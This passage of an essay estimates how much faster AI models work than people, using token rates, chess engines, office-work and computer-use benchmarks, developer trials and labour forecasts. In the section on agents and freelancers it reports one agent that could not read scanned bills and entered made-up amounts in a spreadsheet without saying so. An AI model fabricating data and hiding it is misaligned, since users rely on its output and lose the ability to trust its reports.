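Training can greatly reduce the number of tokens a model needs. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their 12 tasks, and its chains of thought averaged somewhat over 1,000 characters. Qwen3-32B did about equally well overall, but its chains of thought exceeded 10,000 characters. At the same token rate, a model that needs a tenth of the tokens finishes in a tenth of the time.

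### Tokens read and tokens generated

For longer work, one estimate is 7 to 30 million tokens per workday. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the electricity that AI workers would use, originally assumed about 140 million tokens for eight hours of human work. A reader, Mo Putera, then pointed to examples from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose analysts use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to build financial models and charts. He judged that a workday's worth of such tasks cost $7 to $30. At about $1 per million tokens, that gives the 7 to 30 million range, and the post now assumes roughly 10 million.

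A person who thought at Steinhardt's 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens per minute, would get through 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The model seems to need 29 to 125 times as many. But the estimate for the model includes the tokens it reads, and an agent reads far more than it writes. Each time it calls a tool, it gets the whole history of the task as input again. An agent that makes 50 calls with an average history of 100,000 tokens takes in 5 million tokens, even if it writes only a few hundred per call.

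*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), the SemiAnalysis article behind the price estimate, puts the ratio at about 300 tokens read for each token generated. If that ratio holds for the tasks Putera looked at, the model generates only about 23,000 to 100,000 tokens per workday, between a tenth and two-fifths of the 240,000, which reverses the comparison.

At 100 tokens per second, generating that much takes about 4 to 17 minutes. Reading adds less time than its share of the tokens suggests, because the model processes input in parallel and more than 90% of the input in SemiAnalysis's use came from a cache, where the service had stored the results of processing it earlier. The prices are consistent with this. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 if they are cached, and $25 per million output tokens. With 300 tokens read per token generated and 90% of them cached,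 the average is $1.03 per million tokens, close to the $0.99 that Nishball and colleagues estimate.

The token estimate is much less certain, because Putera inferred it from a handful of examples. SemiAnalysis used just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or more than 200 million per working day. Either its agents do at least seven workdays of work per employee every day, or much of the work takes far more than 30 million tokens. According to the forum post, analysts' tasks may also be unusually easy to automate. The post cites tests by the research organisation METR in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to need tens of millions of tokens for tasks that take people only a few hours.

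Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight doesn't reliably give the tokens for an eight-hour task, because the longer task may require proportionally more context, planning, checking and recovery from mistakes. Failed attempts use tokens too, so a model that succeeds half the time needs about twice the tokens of a single attempt for each acceptable result, if a person or program can identify the failures.

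### Three tasks with the same rate ratio

The examples below use invented inputs and assume that the model does the job as well as the person. The model generates 100 tokens per second and the person types 60 words per minute, which gives a rate ratio of 75.

Illustration 1 is the earlier example of copying 600 words, where the speed-up is also 75.

Illustration 2 is a short but demanding essay that takes a person three hours. The model generates 20,800 tokens, of which 800 are the final text and 20,000 are reasoning and drafts:

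10,800 ÷ (20,800 ÷ 100) ≈ 52

Only one token in 26 ends up in the essay. The speed-up is still fairly close to 75, because the person also spends most of the three hours on things other than typing the final text.

Illustration 3 is a software bug that a programmer fixes in an hour. The model generates 300,000 tokens, including several failed attempts, and waits a total of 20 minutes for tests to run:

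3,600 ÷ (300,000 ÷ 100 + 1,200) ≈ 0.9

The model needs 70 minutes and is slower than the programmer.

| Illustration | Person's time | Model's time | Speed-up at 100 tokens per second | Speed-up at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying | 10 min | 8 s | 75 | about 560 |
| 2. Essay | 3 h | 3.5 min | about 52 | about 390 |
| 3. Bug fix | 1 h | 70 min | about 0.9 | about 2.3 |

The last column uses the top speed of GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode, which raises the rate ratio to about 560. The copying and the essay speed up in proportion, but the bug fix does not, because the tests take 20 minutes at any token rate.

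The assumption of 300,000 tokens is pessimistic. The estimate based on SemiAnalysis's figures is at most about 12,500 generated tokens per hour of human work. With that many tokens, at 100 tokens per second, the model would fix the bug in 22 minutes, a speed-up of about 2.7. Because the tests take 20 minutes, the speed-up could never exceed 3, however fast the model generated text.

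## Different abilities: for which tasks "faster" has a meaning

All three illustrations assume that the model does the job as well as the person. A speed-up means little without that assumption, because anyone can finish a job quickly by doing it badly. Much of the thread under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is about what to do when the model does as well as the person on some tasks but not on others.

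### A calculator, GPT-4 and a person

Erdil argued there that speed trades off against breadth and quality. A system that does one simple task can do it very fast, but each step tends to take longer as developers make systems more general and give them harder tasks. A calculator multiplies faster than GPT-4, and GPT-4 writes faster than a person. Anyone who concludes that GPT-4 therefore thinks faster than a person should also conclude that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Erdil considered this a useless way to talk about thinking speed.

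To deal with such cases, a commenter proposed calling one system faster or slower than another only on problems that both can solve. By this rule, the commenter estimated that the language models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people and cost much less.

Erdil replied that he would then say the AI is faster at a specific range of tasks, not that it thinks faster. He wanted a general notion of thinking speed because people use one to argue that AIs will speed up the course of history. The commenter answered that the rule also works for large classes of tasks, and that the natural class is the harder of the tasks that both systems can solve. To know whether AIs will speed up research, we would have to compare them with people at research, which the commenter thought AIs could not yet do on their own.

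The rule works well for the calculator. The calculator beats GPT-4 at arithmetic and GPT-4 beats a person at writing text, but these results are for different tasks, so they don't rank the three. The preference for harder tasks also makes sense, because when someone names the capital of France, most of their time goes into reading the question and typing the answer, so the result is a poor measure of how fast they think.

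### How far the trade-off between speed and quality goes

Several of the measurements from earlier sections fit Erdil's trade-off. GPT-4 was slower than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the small model that drew Willison's pelican quickly drew a worse one. Breadth involves a trade-off as well, since the small model that Xu and colleagues trained on just 12 tasks matched a larger general model with far less text. Chains of thought also improve quality but take more time. According to MIT's account of de Varda's research, reasoning models can take a bit longer than earlier models but solve problems that those models would have got wrong.

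The trade-off between speed and quality applies only within a given budget and generation of technology. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed for customers who pay for the extra speed. GPT-6 Astra is a far better model than GPT-4 and generates almost seven times as many tokens per second as GPT-4 did in 2023. So a high token rate is not evidence that a model's work is poor.

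### Thing X and Thing Y

Another commenter thought the comparison made no sense for the AIs of 2024, because language models do "Thing X at Speed A" and brains do "Thing Y at Speed B". The commenter didn't know what it would mean to compare A with B. Nobody could give a language model some money and an email account and expect it to found a company.

The same commenter still expected that AIs would eventually think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil thought this claim was too ill-defined to be true or false, so the commenter described an AI that founds a start-up. The AI would look up a point of corporate tax law, or realise that the answer isn't online and email an expert. It would write a job advertisement, draw up a shortlist of offices and redesign the product after early feedback. It would do each of these 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder and at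 least as well as the best founder who works remotely. The commenter thought this might be decades away.

The two positions are compatible, because the objection no longer applies when the AI and the person do the same job. The objection may even support such comparisons, since a crane and a weightlifter raise a load by very different means, yet we can time how long each takes to get it onto a truck. Differences in process are a good reason not to divide tokens by words of inner speech, but we can still compare finishing times.

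The founder example also shows how much a speed claim has to specify. The commenter named the tasks and the quality, and limited the factor of 10 to 100 to work that does not involve waiting for other people. Founders spend a lot of time waiting for customers, lawyers and job applicants, so founding a whole company would speed up less than any of the activities on the list.

### Chess engines with extra time

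The thread started from the claim that AI does every task it can do at all "far far faster" than people. Erdil offered chess as a counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs for ordinary computers were rated at about 2,400 to 2,500 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Erdil said they too could have matched the top players with orders of magnitude more time per move.

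How much more time can be estimated from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which puts Kasparov's rating at the time at 2,860 and cites a rule of thumb that doubling an engine's computation adds about 70 points. The ordinary programs were 360 to 460 points behind, or 5.1 to 6.6 doublings:

2^(360 ÷ 70) ≈ 35 and 2^(460 ÷ 70) ≈ 95

If Kasparov took three minutes per move, the program would need roughly two to five hours. But the rule of thumb is unreliable. When the post's author halved the computation of Stockfish 8, a strong engine from 2016, it lost between 14 points at the highest setting and 335 at the lowest. If a 1997 program had gained only 35 points per doubling, it would have needed about 1,200 to 9,000 times as long as Kasparov.

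Another commenter doubted that extra time would have helped the machines so much. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, more time had historically favoured people, because they search fewer moves and choose them better. If every position has 30 legal moves, a program that examines all of them needs 30 times as long to look one move further ahead. A person who considers only the best three can use the same increase to look about three moves further ahead, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. Real engines skip many moves, so their disadvantage was smaller than this.

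A chess match from July 1998 fits this view. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, played eight games against Rebel 10, a Dutch PC program. Rediff's *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand* (1998) covers the fast games, Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998) covers the slow ones, and Rebel's *Press releases* collects other newspapers' accounts.

| Time limit | Games | Rebel's points | Anand's points |
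|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes per player | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 15 minutes per player | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Two slow games are very little evidence, and Rebel was short of time when it lost the second one. Erdil had pointed out that a person who thought ten times more slowly would also lose to top players at equal time limits, so losing is compatible with being slow. But such a person would lose at every time limit, and Rebel won the fast games. Whether Rebel was faster than Anand seems to have depended on the quality of play. On the same PC, it needed less time than he did to play as well as he did with five minutes, but probably more to play as well as he did with 2 hours 40 minutes.

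Erdil and this commenter were partly arguing about different things. A third commenter explained that Erdil wanted to give extra time only to the machine, while the correspondence argument gives it to both sides. The second commenter objected that extra time for one side changes the task. If the machine alone gets unlimited time, machines have been better than people at chess and Go ever since someone wrote down a method for searching every possible game, even if a single move would take longer than the age of the universe. This is a good reason to set a time limit in any comparison, but a limit of a few hours or days per move would still allow Erdil's slow but strong program.

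The commenter also thought that a PC with perhaps 16 megabytes of memory could not have used so much time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that the amount of memory makes only a few points' difference for Stockfish. That result applies to modern engines at ordinary time limits, so it weakens the objection but doesn't settle it.

The same post tested an old program directly by running Rebel 6, from the 1990s, on a modern computer against a recent version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was worse but not by how much. Comparing two versions of Stockfish worked better. In games of 30 seconds or less, the 2013 version needed about 32 times as much computation as the 2021 version to play equally well. A speed comparison should fix the quality first, as this one did at an even score, and then measure how much longer one side needs to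 reach it.

Today's correspondence chess players use engines, so their games are no longer contests between people and machines. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* tentatively suggests that the person still contributes by telling the engine which lines to analyse.

### Are machines always faster once they can do a task?

Erdil also called the "far far faster" claim a tautology, because people don't say that an AI can do a task until it beats the best humans at a practical speed. When Go programs played at the level of good amateurs, nobody said that computers could play Go better than any human, but very slowly.

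He is right that the usual meaning of "can do" excludes very slow successes. If a program needed a century per move, few people would say it can play. But this only guarantees that the machine isn't hopelessly slow, not that it will be 10 or 1,000 times faster than a person. The claim that it usually will be could still be false.

Erdil suggested a version he found more meaningful, in which the extra computation that AI needs to match the best people falls steeply over time, so AI goes from much slower than people to much faster in a short while. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best players. That is slow, but it measures how playing strength grew, not how speed changed at a fixed strength.

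*A closer look at chess scalings* puts the year PC programs overtook the best human players at about 2005. If, as estimated, they needed 35 to 95 times as long as Kasparov to play equally well in 1997, the gap halved every 15 to 19 months. At that pace, programs would take roughly 16 to 21 years to go from 100 times slower than the world champion to 100 times faster. Better programs can shorten this considerably. Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, so the hardware was already fast enough.

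A fourth commenter proposed limiting the claim to machine learning, which excludes Deep Blue and other programs whose rules people wrote by hand. The revised claim is that whenever a machine-learning system reaches human level at a task, it should be possible to run it significantly faster than a person. Physical tasks are the obvious place to look for exceptions. Robots are often slower than people, although they are also worse at most of the same tasks. A self-driving car may have fewer accidents than a human driver but still has to keep to the speed of traffic. One commenter wondered how much Waymo, the robotaxi company, could speed up a simulation before its software failed to keep up. That would measure how fast the software makes decisions, but faster decisions would not shorten a real trip.

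We have a general reason to expect the claim to hold for purely mental work. A model that generates 100 tokens per second around the clock produces 300 times as many tokens per day as a person who thinks at one token per second for eight hours. If a person solves a problem in a month, the model would be slower only if it needed more tokens than that person would produce in 300 months, or 25 years. People who have worked on a problem for 25 years without solving it rarely solve it soon after, so a model that hasn't solved a problem after that much thought will probably never solve it. The model would therefore be faster than the person on nearly all the problems it does solve.

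One token per second is a low estimate for a person. At the speed of speech, 160 words per minute, the 25 years become seven. The analogy with people may also be wrong, since chess engines keep improving with far more search than any person could do. The argument also leaves out waiting time, which made the model in the bug-fix illustration slower than the programmer. It supports the claim that when models find a solution, they usually spend less time thinking than people do, but not that they finish every job sooner.

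### Defining speed by task class and quality

The dispute becomes easier to settle with a more exact version of the task speed-up. For a single task, it is

the time a person of a stated skill needs to reach a stated quality ÷ the time the model needs to reach the same quality

If the model doesn't reach the required quality within a set time limit, its speed-up for that task is zero. The quality standard could be an even score in chess, a program that passes its tests, or an essay that graders rate as highly as the person's. The speed-up depends as much on who the person is as on the quality standard. By this definition, an ordinary chess program in 1997 was faster than nearly every amateur but slower than Kasparov.

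One number can't describe a whole class of tasks, so the result should be a distribution. Suppose that a model attempts ten tasks, with these invented speed-ups:

0, 0, 0.5, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 75, 240

The average is 39, mostly because of the last task, and the median is 7.5. A useful summary would be that the model fails at two tasks, is slower than the person at one, and is 2 to 240 times faster at seven.

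Comparing only tasks that both can do would exclude the two failures and double the median to 15. It could also make a better model look slower. If a new model also solved those two tasks, but took twice as long as the person, the median for tasks both can do would fall from 15 to 7.5, even though the new model is at least as good and as fast as the old one on every task. Counting failures as zero avoids this, since the median for all ten tasks stays at 7.5. Any statement of how fast a model does tasks should therefore also give the share of tasks it can do.

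### When a tenth of the job stays slow

Most jobs combine tasks with very different speed-ups. If the parts have to follow one another, the speed-up for the whole job is

S = 1 ÷ (f₁ / s₁ + f₂ / s₂ + …)

Each f is a part's share of the person's time, and each s is the speed-up for that part. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If 90% of the work goes 50 times faster and 10% goes no faster than before, then

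S = 1 ÷ (0.9 / 50 + 0.1 / 1) = 1 ÷ 0.118 ≈ 8.5

For a job that takes a person ten hours, the fast part shrinks from nine hours to just under 11 minutes, but the slow part still takes an hour, so the whole job is done about 8.5 times faster. Averaging the two speed-ups, weighted by the person's time, would give 45, more than five times the actual figure.

The table shows how the result depends on the remaining tenth.

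| The other 10% of the job | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Also goes 50 times faster | 12 min | 50 |
| Goes 5 times faster | 23 min | 26 |
| Takes as long as before | 1 h 11 min | 8.5 |
| Is impossible for the model; a person does it after 30 minutes of catching up | 1 h 41 min | 6 |
| Takes the model twice as long as a person | 2 h 11 min | 4.6 |
| Is impossible for the model, and nobody else does it | never finished | 0 |

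A faster model barely helps with the third case. If the model did its 90% of the work 500 times faster instead of 50 times, the overall speed-up would rise only from 8.5 to 9.8, and it could never exceed 10. Running the parts in parallel can't raise it above 10 either, because the slow part still takes an hour.

People can partly get around the limit by changing the job. A company could drop a slow approval step or use a faster test. The shares in the formula come from the way people do the job now, so the calculation is least reliable when the work is easy to reorganise.

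### Sped-up humans and sped-up workers

Steinhardt distinguishes a "sped-up human" from a "sped-up worker". A sped-up human would have a person's strengths and weaknesses and would do everything faster by about the same factor. A sped-up worker does a particular kind of work faster, but its strengths and weaknesses can be quite different from a person's. One speed is therefore enough to describe a sped-up human, but for a sped-up worker we also need to know which work it does faster and how well it does it.

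The AI founder in the thread is a sped-up human for the purpose of running a company. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* describes something similar for a future in which AI has fully automated AI research. It guesses that each copy of such an AI would work at 50 times human speed and be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After some time to adapt, a copy might rank around hundredth in similar professions. Unlike most statements about AI speed, this guess specifies a class of tasks and a quality standard.

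Present models are much closer to sped-up workers, and they can do far more kinds of work than when Erdil wrote his post. Several premises of that thread no longer hold. One commenter said that models could write little except boilerplate and small new programs. METR has since tested models on programming tasks that take people hours, and analysts at SemiAnalysis have Claude build financial models. Another commenter said that faster generation had no value because a model would go badly wrong or get stuck in a loop within minutes. Customers now pay extra for faster generation, largely to run agents. The claim that AIs can't do research on their own is also out of date, at least for parts of research projects.

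Language models' abilities remain uneven in ways that would be strange in a person. In Greenblatt's tests from January 2026, leading models solved many competition problems without writing out any reasoning but often failed to combine three facts. People who know the facts find combining them much easier than solving competition problems.

Speed-ups are also uneven across tasks that models do well. In the sums that Vankov and colleagues tested, people took longer when there was a second digit, while GPT-OSS-120B used almost no extra tokens. At a constant token rate, the model's speed-up is therefore larger for the harder sums.

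## How long whole tasks take

In timed comparisons on the same work, language models range from 327 times faster than a person to about 30 times slower. The studies differ in their tasks and models, and also in when they stop timing. Some stop when the model delivers its work, others only after a person has checked that work and fixed or redone it.

### Office work before and after checking

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) calculated the speed-up both ways. Their test, built at OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as making spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which.

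Professionals reported how long each task takes them, and other experts checked their figures. The average was 404 minutes, or almost seven hours. The models' times include only the period from sending the request to receiving the finished work. By this measure, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals, or about 4.5 minutes per task.

But experts preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's in only 39% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. Reviewing took 109 minutes on average:

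404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

The expert saves about 44 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Work better than the professional's | Speed-up, generation only | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
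| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The faster a model finished, the less time it saved. With GPT-4o, the fastest of the four, the expert would have taken longer than without a model.

The figure of 1.12 is probably too low, because the calculation treats all work that isn't better than the professional's as unusable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing work, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only that share of the 61%, the speed-up would be about 2.2. On the other hand, the prompts contained all the context the model needed, which is rare in real work, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers left some of it out.

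Newer models would win more often than GPT-5. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, a model that takes 4.5 minutes can speed up the task by at most 3.6 times, even if its work is always good enough. Current models at standard speeds generate text about 40 to 60 times as fast as someone who types 60 words per minute. The 90-fold speed-up for generation alone is of a similar size, but the speed-ups that include checking are far smaller.

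### Agents and freelancers

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 48 freelancers and four AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, such as analysing stock prices, checking attendance records and designing a logo. Programs scored the results at several checkpoints. On tasks that both groups completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast.

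The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and graphics, while the freelancers mostly worked in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from this difference in method, and a freelancer who wrote a program for the same step might also have saved time.

The 8.5 figure leaves out the agents' failures, which were common. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and entered them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Anyone using that spreadsheet has to check it against the bills, and the agent's total doesn't include that time.

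The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recordings involved AI. Those who gave the AI a single step were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who left the whole task to the AI were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its output. Judging by the percentages, though, the slower group had only about three recordings, and Wang and colleagues note that these freelancers also tended to have less expertise in the task.

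In another test, a person shared a data analysis with an agent called Manus, which had failed on its own because it couldn't navigate the folders. The person collected the files first, Manus completed the analysis, and the job took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone.

### Working through a screen

Computer-use agents operate a computer as a person does, by clicking and typing. Before each action, the agent receives a screenshot and decides what to do. In 2025 this was extremely slow. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) report in *OSWorld-Human* that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They think a person with basic computer skills should manage this in under 30 seconds.

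One study measured how long two agents spent on each part of their work in 39 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday jobs in programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird. One of them, Agent S2, spent 53% of its time planning and 34% checking whether its last action had worked. Screenshots, clicks and typing together took about 3%.

Nearly all the time went into running models, which spent most of it reading the history of the task, including earlier screenshots. Steps late in a task could take three times as long as those at the start. Even the best agents also took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, and *UI-CUBE* (2025) found that agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks.

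By September 2026 the best agents had roughly caught up with people on OSWorld. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran many models on 50 representative tasks, timing each attempt from when the agent received its instructions until it finished or gave up. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds per task. The published reference for people is a score of 72.36% and a time of 111.94 seconds, so Astra was 1.25 times as fast.

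The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.3 for Claude Opus 5 at low effort and 1.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. At standard speeds, all three models have a rate ratio of about 40. The speed-ups are rough because the human reference covers the original set of 369 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues also plot that reference against median times, whereas 89.5 seconds is a mean. But these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between a speed-up of 1.25 and a rate ratio of 40.

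Astra wrote only 1,579 tokens per task. It spent 13.8 seconds waiting for the computer and averaged 21 tokens per second over the remaining 75.7 seconds. This was less than half its usual speed, because it also had to process screenshots and wait for responses to start. It took about 13 seconds per round before acting, but made up for this by sending about three actions at once. Restricting Astra to one action per response at its highest effort setting raised the average time from 127 to 183 seconds.

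Agents sometimes finished tasks sooner when they generated more tokens. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated about 1,600 tokens per task and took 492 seconds. At medium effort, it generated about 4,100 tokens and took 268 seconds, because it needed 32.5 steps instead of 56. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations.

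A faster computer, by contrast, made Astra slower. Standard test systems take two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, mostly because they pause deliberately to give programs time to respond. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut this to under 30 milliseconds, Astra's average time rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. In one task, Astra opened the "Save As" window and received a screenshot from before the window had appeared. It asked for another, which came 5.8 seconds later.

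People are still much faster than agents at very short tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on single components of a user interface. The fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 71.8 seconds per successful task, which implies that a person takes about three seconds. These agents used small models, but even Astra, which takes 13 seconds per round on OSWorld, would be slower than a person.

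### Video games

In 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, streamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game from the 1990s. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the model finished the game after 813 hours. PC Gamer puts the time for a human player at about 26 hours, so the model took about 31 times as long. It spent some of that time looking for an item that exists only in the remake of the game.

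A second run took 406.5 hours, still almost 16 times as long as a person takes. Zhang had improved the software that connects the model to the game, and the run used a newer version of the model. A higher token rate may also have helped, but better decisions can save far more time in a game like this, because a wrong idea can waste hours.

In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) had people play *Pokémon Emerald* up to the first important opponent. Average players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner, someone who practises finishing games as fast as possible, took 18 minutes. AI agents need thousands of steps and millions of reasoning tokens for the same part.

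At 50 tokens per second, a model takes 5.6 hours to generate a million tokens, about four times the 1 hour 22 minutes that the average player needs for the whole stretch. Yet the rate ratio at that speed is about 38. A higher token rate would help a lot, since generation takes up so much of the time. To match the player's time, the model would have to generate about 200 tokens per second, and that leaves no time for the game itself.

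*SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how directly a model plays by counting game frames instead of elapsed time. Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to win the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474 and Grok 4.6 needed 477,140. The human world record is about 40,435 frames. Opus 5 was therefore about four times slower than the record, and average players in *Emerald* were 4.6 times slower than the best speedrunner. This hints that Opus 5 may play about as directly as an ordinary person, but the evidence is weak because the games are different.

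Newer models can still take a long time to finish a task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours to complete the puzzle game *Portal*, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

### Developers who work with AI

Most professional work with AI involves a person who gives instructions, waits and reviews the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed such work in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

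Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, a speed-up of 0.84. The models wrote code many times faster than the developers could type, but the measured time covered the whole task. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to be careful with speed-ups that people report from memory.

The result comes from 16 experienced developers using early-2025 tools and is now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who were in the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

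METR considers even these results unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate is right, the trial missed some tasks with a tenfold speed-up.

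AI agents also made it harder to say how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and didn't know how much time to report. Suppose an agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and checking its work. The task takes 70 minutes from start to finish, but only ten minutes of the developer's time. If the developer would have needed an hour without the agent, the speed-up is 0.86 by the first measure and 6 by the second. A faster model would improve only the first, unless the developer watches the agent run.

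### Agent working hours at OpenAI

AI companies have started to report how long their agents run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that in mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours that people worked. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

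The figure mainly shows that researchers now run agents for long periods, often several at once. It counts hours of running time regardless of what the agents achieve, so it doesn't show that researchers get four times as much done. If OpenAI doubled the speed of its agents and gave them the same tasks, the figure would fall to about 1.6, even though the agents would finish the work sooner.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But among successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

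Waiting for a person to intervene can add a lot of idle time. If an agent takes one hour to do a task that would take a person six, the speed-up is 6. If it also has to wait two hours for an answer because the researcher is in a meeting, the speed-up drops to 2. OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind its usage figures, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort. The supply of computing power also limits progress.

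### What a tenfold faster model would change

GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld provide a basis for estimating how much time a higher token rate would save. At 54 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured at a higher effort setting, Astra's 1,579 tokens take 29.2 seconds to generate. That leaves 46.5 seconds of the agent's time for reading, network delays and the start of each response. In the middle column of the table, only the token rate is higher. In the last column, everything else the agent does is ten times faster as well.

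| | Now | Token rate × 10 | All of the agent's time ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating tokens | 29.2 s | 2.9 s | 2.9 s |
| Reading and other delays | 46.5 s | 46.5 s | 4.7 s |
| Waiting for the computer | 13.8 s | 13.8 s | 13.8 s |
| Total | 89.5 s | 63.2 s | 21.4 s |
| Task speed-up | 1.25 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Rate ratio | about 40 | about 400 | about 400 |

Generating tokens ten times as fast raises the task speed-up only from 1.25 to 1.8, and generating them instantly would still leave it below 1.9. Processing prompts and screenshots faster helps more, but the token rate doesn't measure how quickly the service does this.

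Human checking reduces the speed-ups further, to 0.9, 1.2 and 2.2 if a person spends 30 seconds looking over each result. In the GDPval calculation with one try, checking and redoing take up so much of the time that making GPT-5 ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.14.

Each retry adds reviewing time as well as generation time. An expert who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts needs about 2.6 on average, which takes 291 minutes. Generation takes less than 12 of those minutes, and reviewing takes the rest.

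A faster model is more useful if the time saved goes into better work. More reasoning improved GPT-5's results on GDPval. If the share of its work that was good enough rose from 39% to 60%, the speed-up from one try by the model would be about 1.5 times, even if it still took 4.5 minutes per task.

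## What a rough ratio can support: forecasts of AI labour and other uses

Forecasters often use tokens to estimate how much work future AIs will do, because they can't time a model that doesn't exist yet. They estimate how many tokens a company's chips can generate, divide by the number a person gets through in the same time, and express the result as workers or years of work. The forecast depends on the human rate they choose. They also assume that a model needs about one token for each token of human thought, and that the model can do the work at all.

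### Steinhardt's 3,400 years

In his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt asked how long a company could run a model on the amount of computation it had used for training. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same computation pays for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, or as many tokens. He put human thinking at 500 tokens per minute:

9 × 10¹¹ ÷ 500 = 1.8 × 10⁹ minutes ≈ 3,400 years

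These are years of thinking day and night. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 15,000 years to get through as many tokens. The table repeats the calculation with the human rates that Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* assume.

| Human rate | Years, day and night | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens per minute (*AI 2027*) | 2,100 | 9,400 |
| 500 tokens per minute (Steinhardt) | 3,400 | 15,000 |
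| 100 tokens per minute (Aschenbrenner) | 17,000 | 75,000 |

The highest figure is 35 times the lowest, although the amount of computation is the same.

Steinhardt forecast that a model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work, with a 50% chance that the true figure would be between 400,000 and 10 million. That range reflects his uncertainty about computing power and training data. He kept the human rate fixed at 500 tokens per minute, so the range is too narrow for anyone who doubts that rate.

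He also expected each copy to work at five times human speed, which would fit the 1.8 million years into 2.4 months. Matching that would take 9 million people who never stop thinking, or 39 million who work normal hours.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

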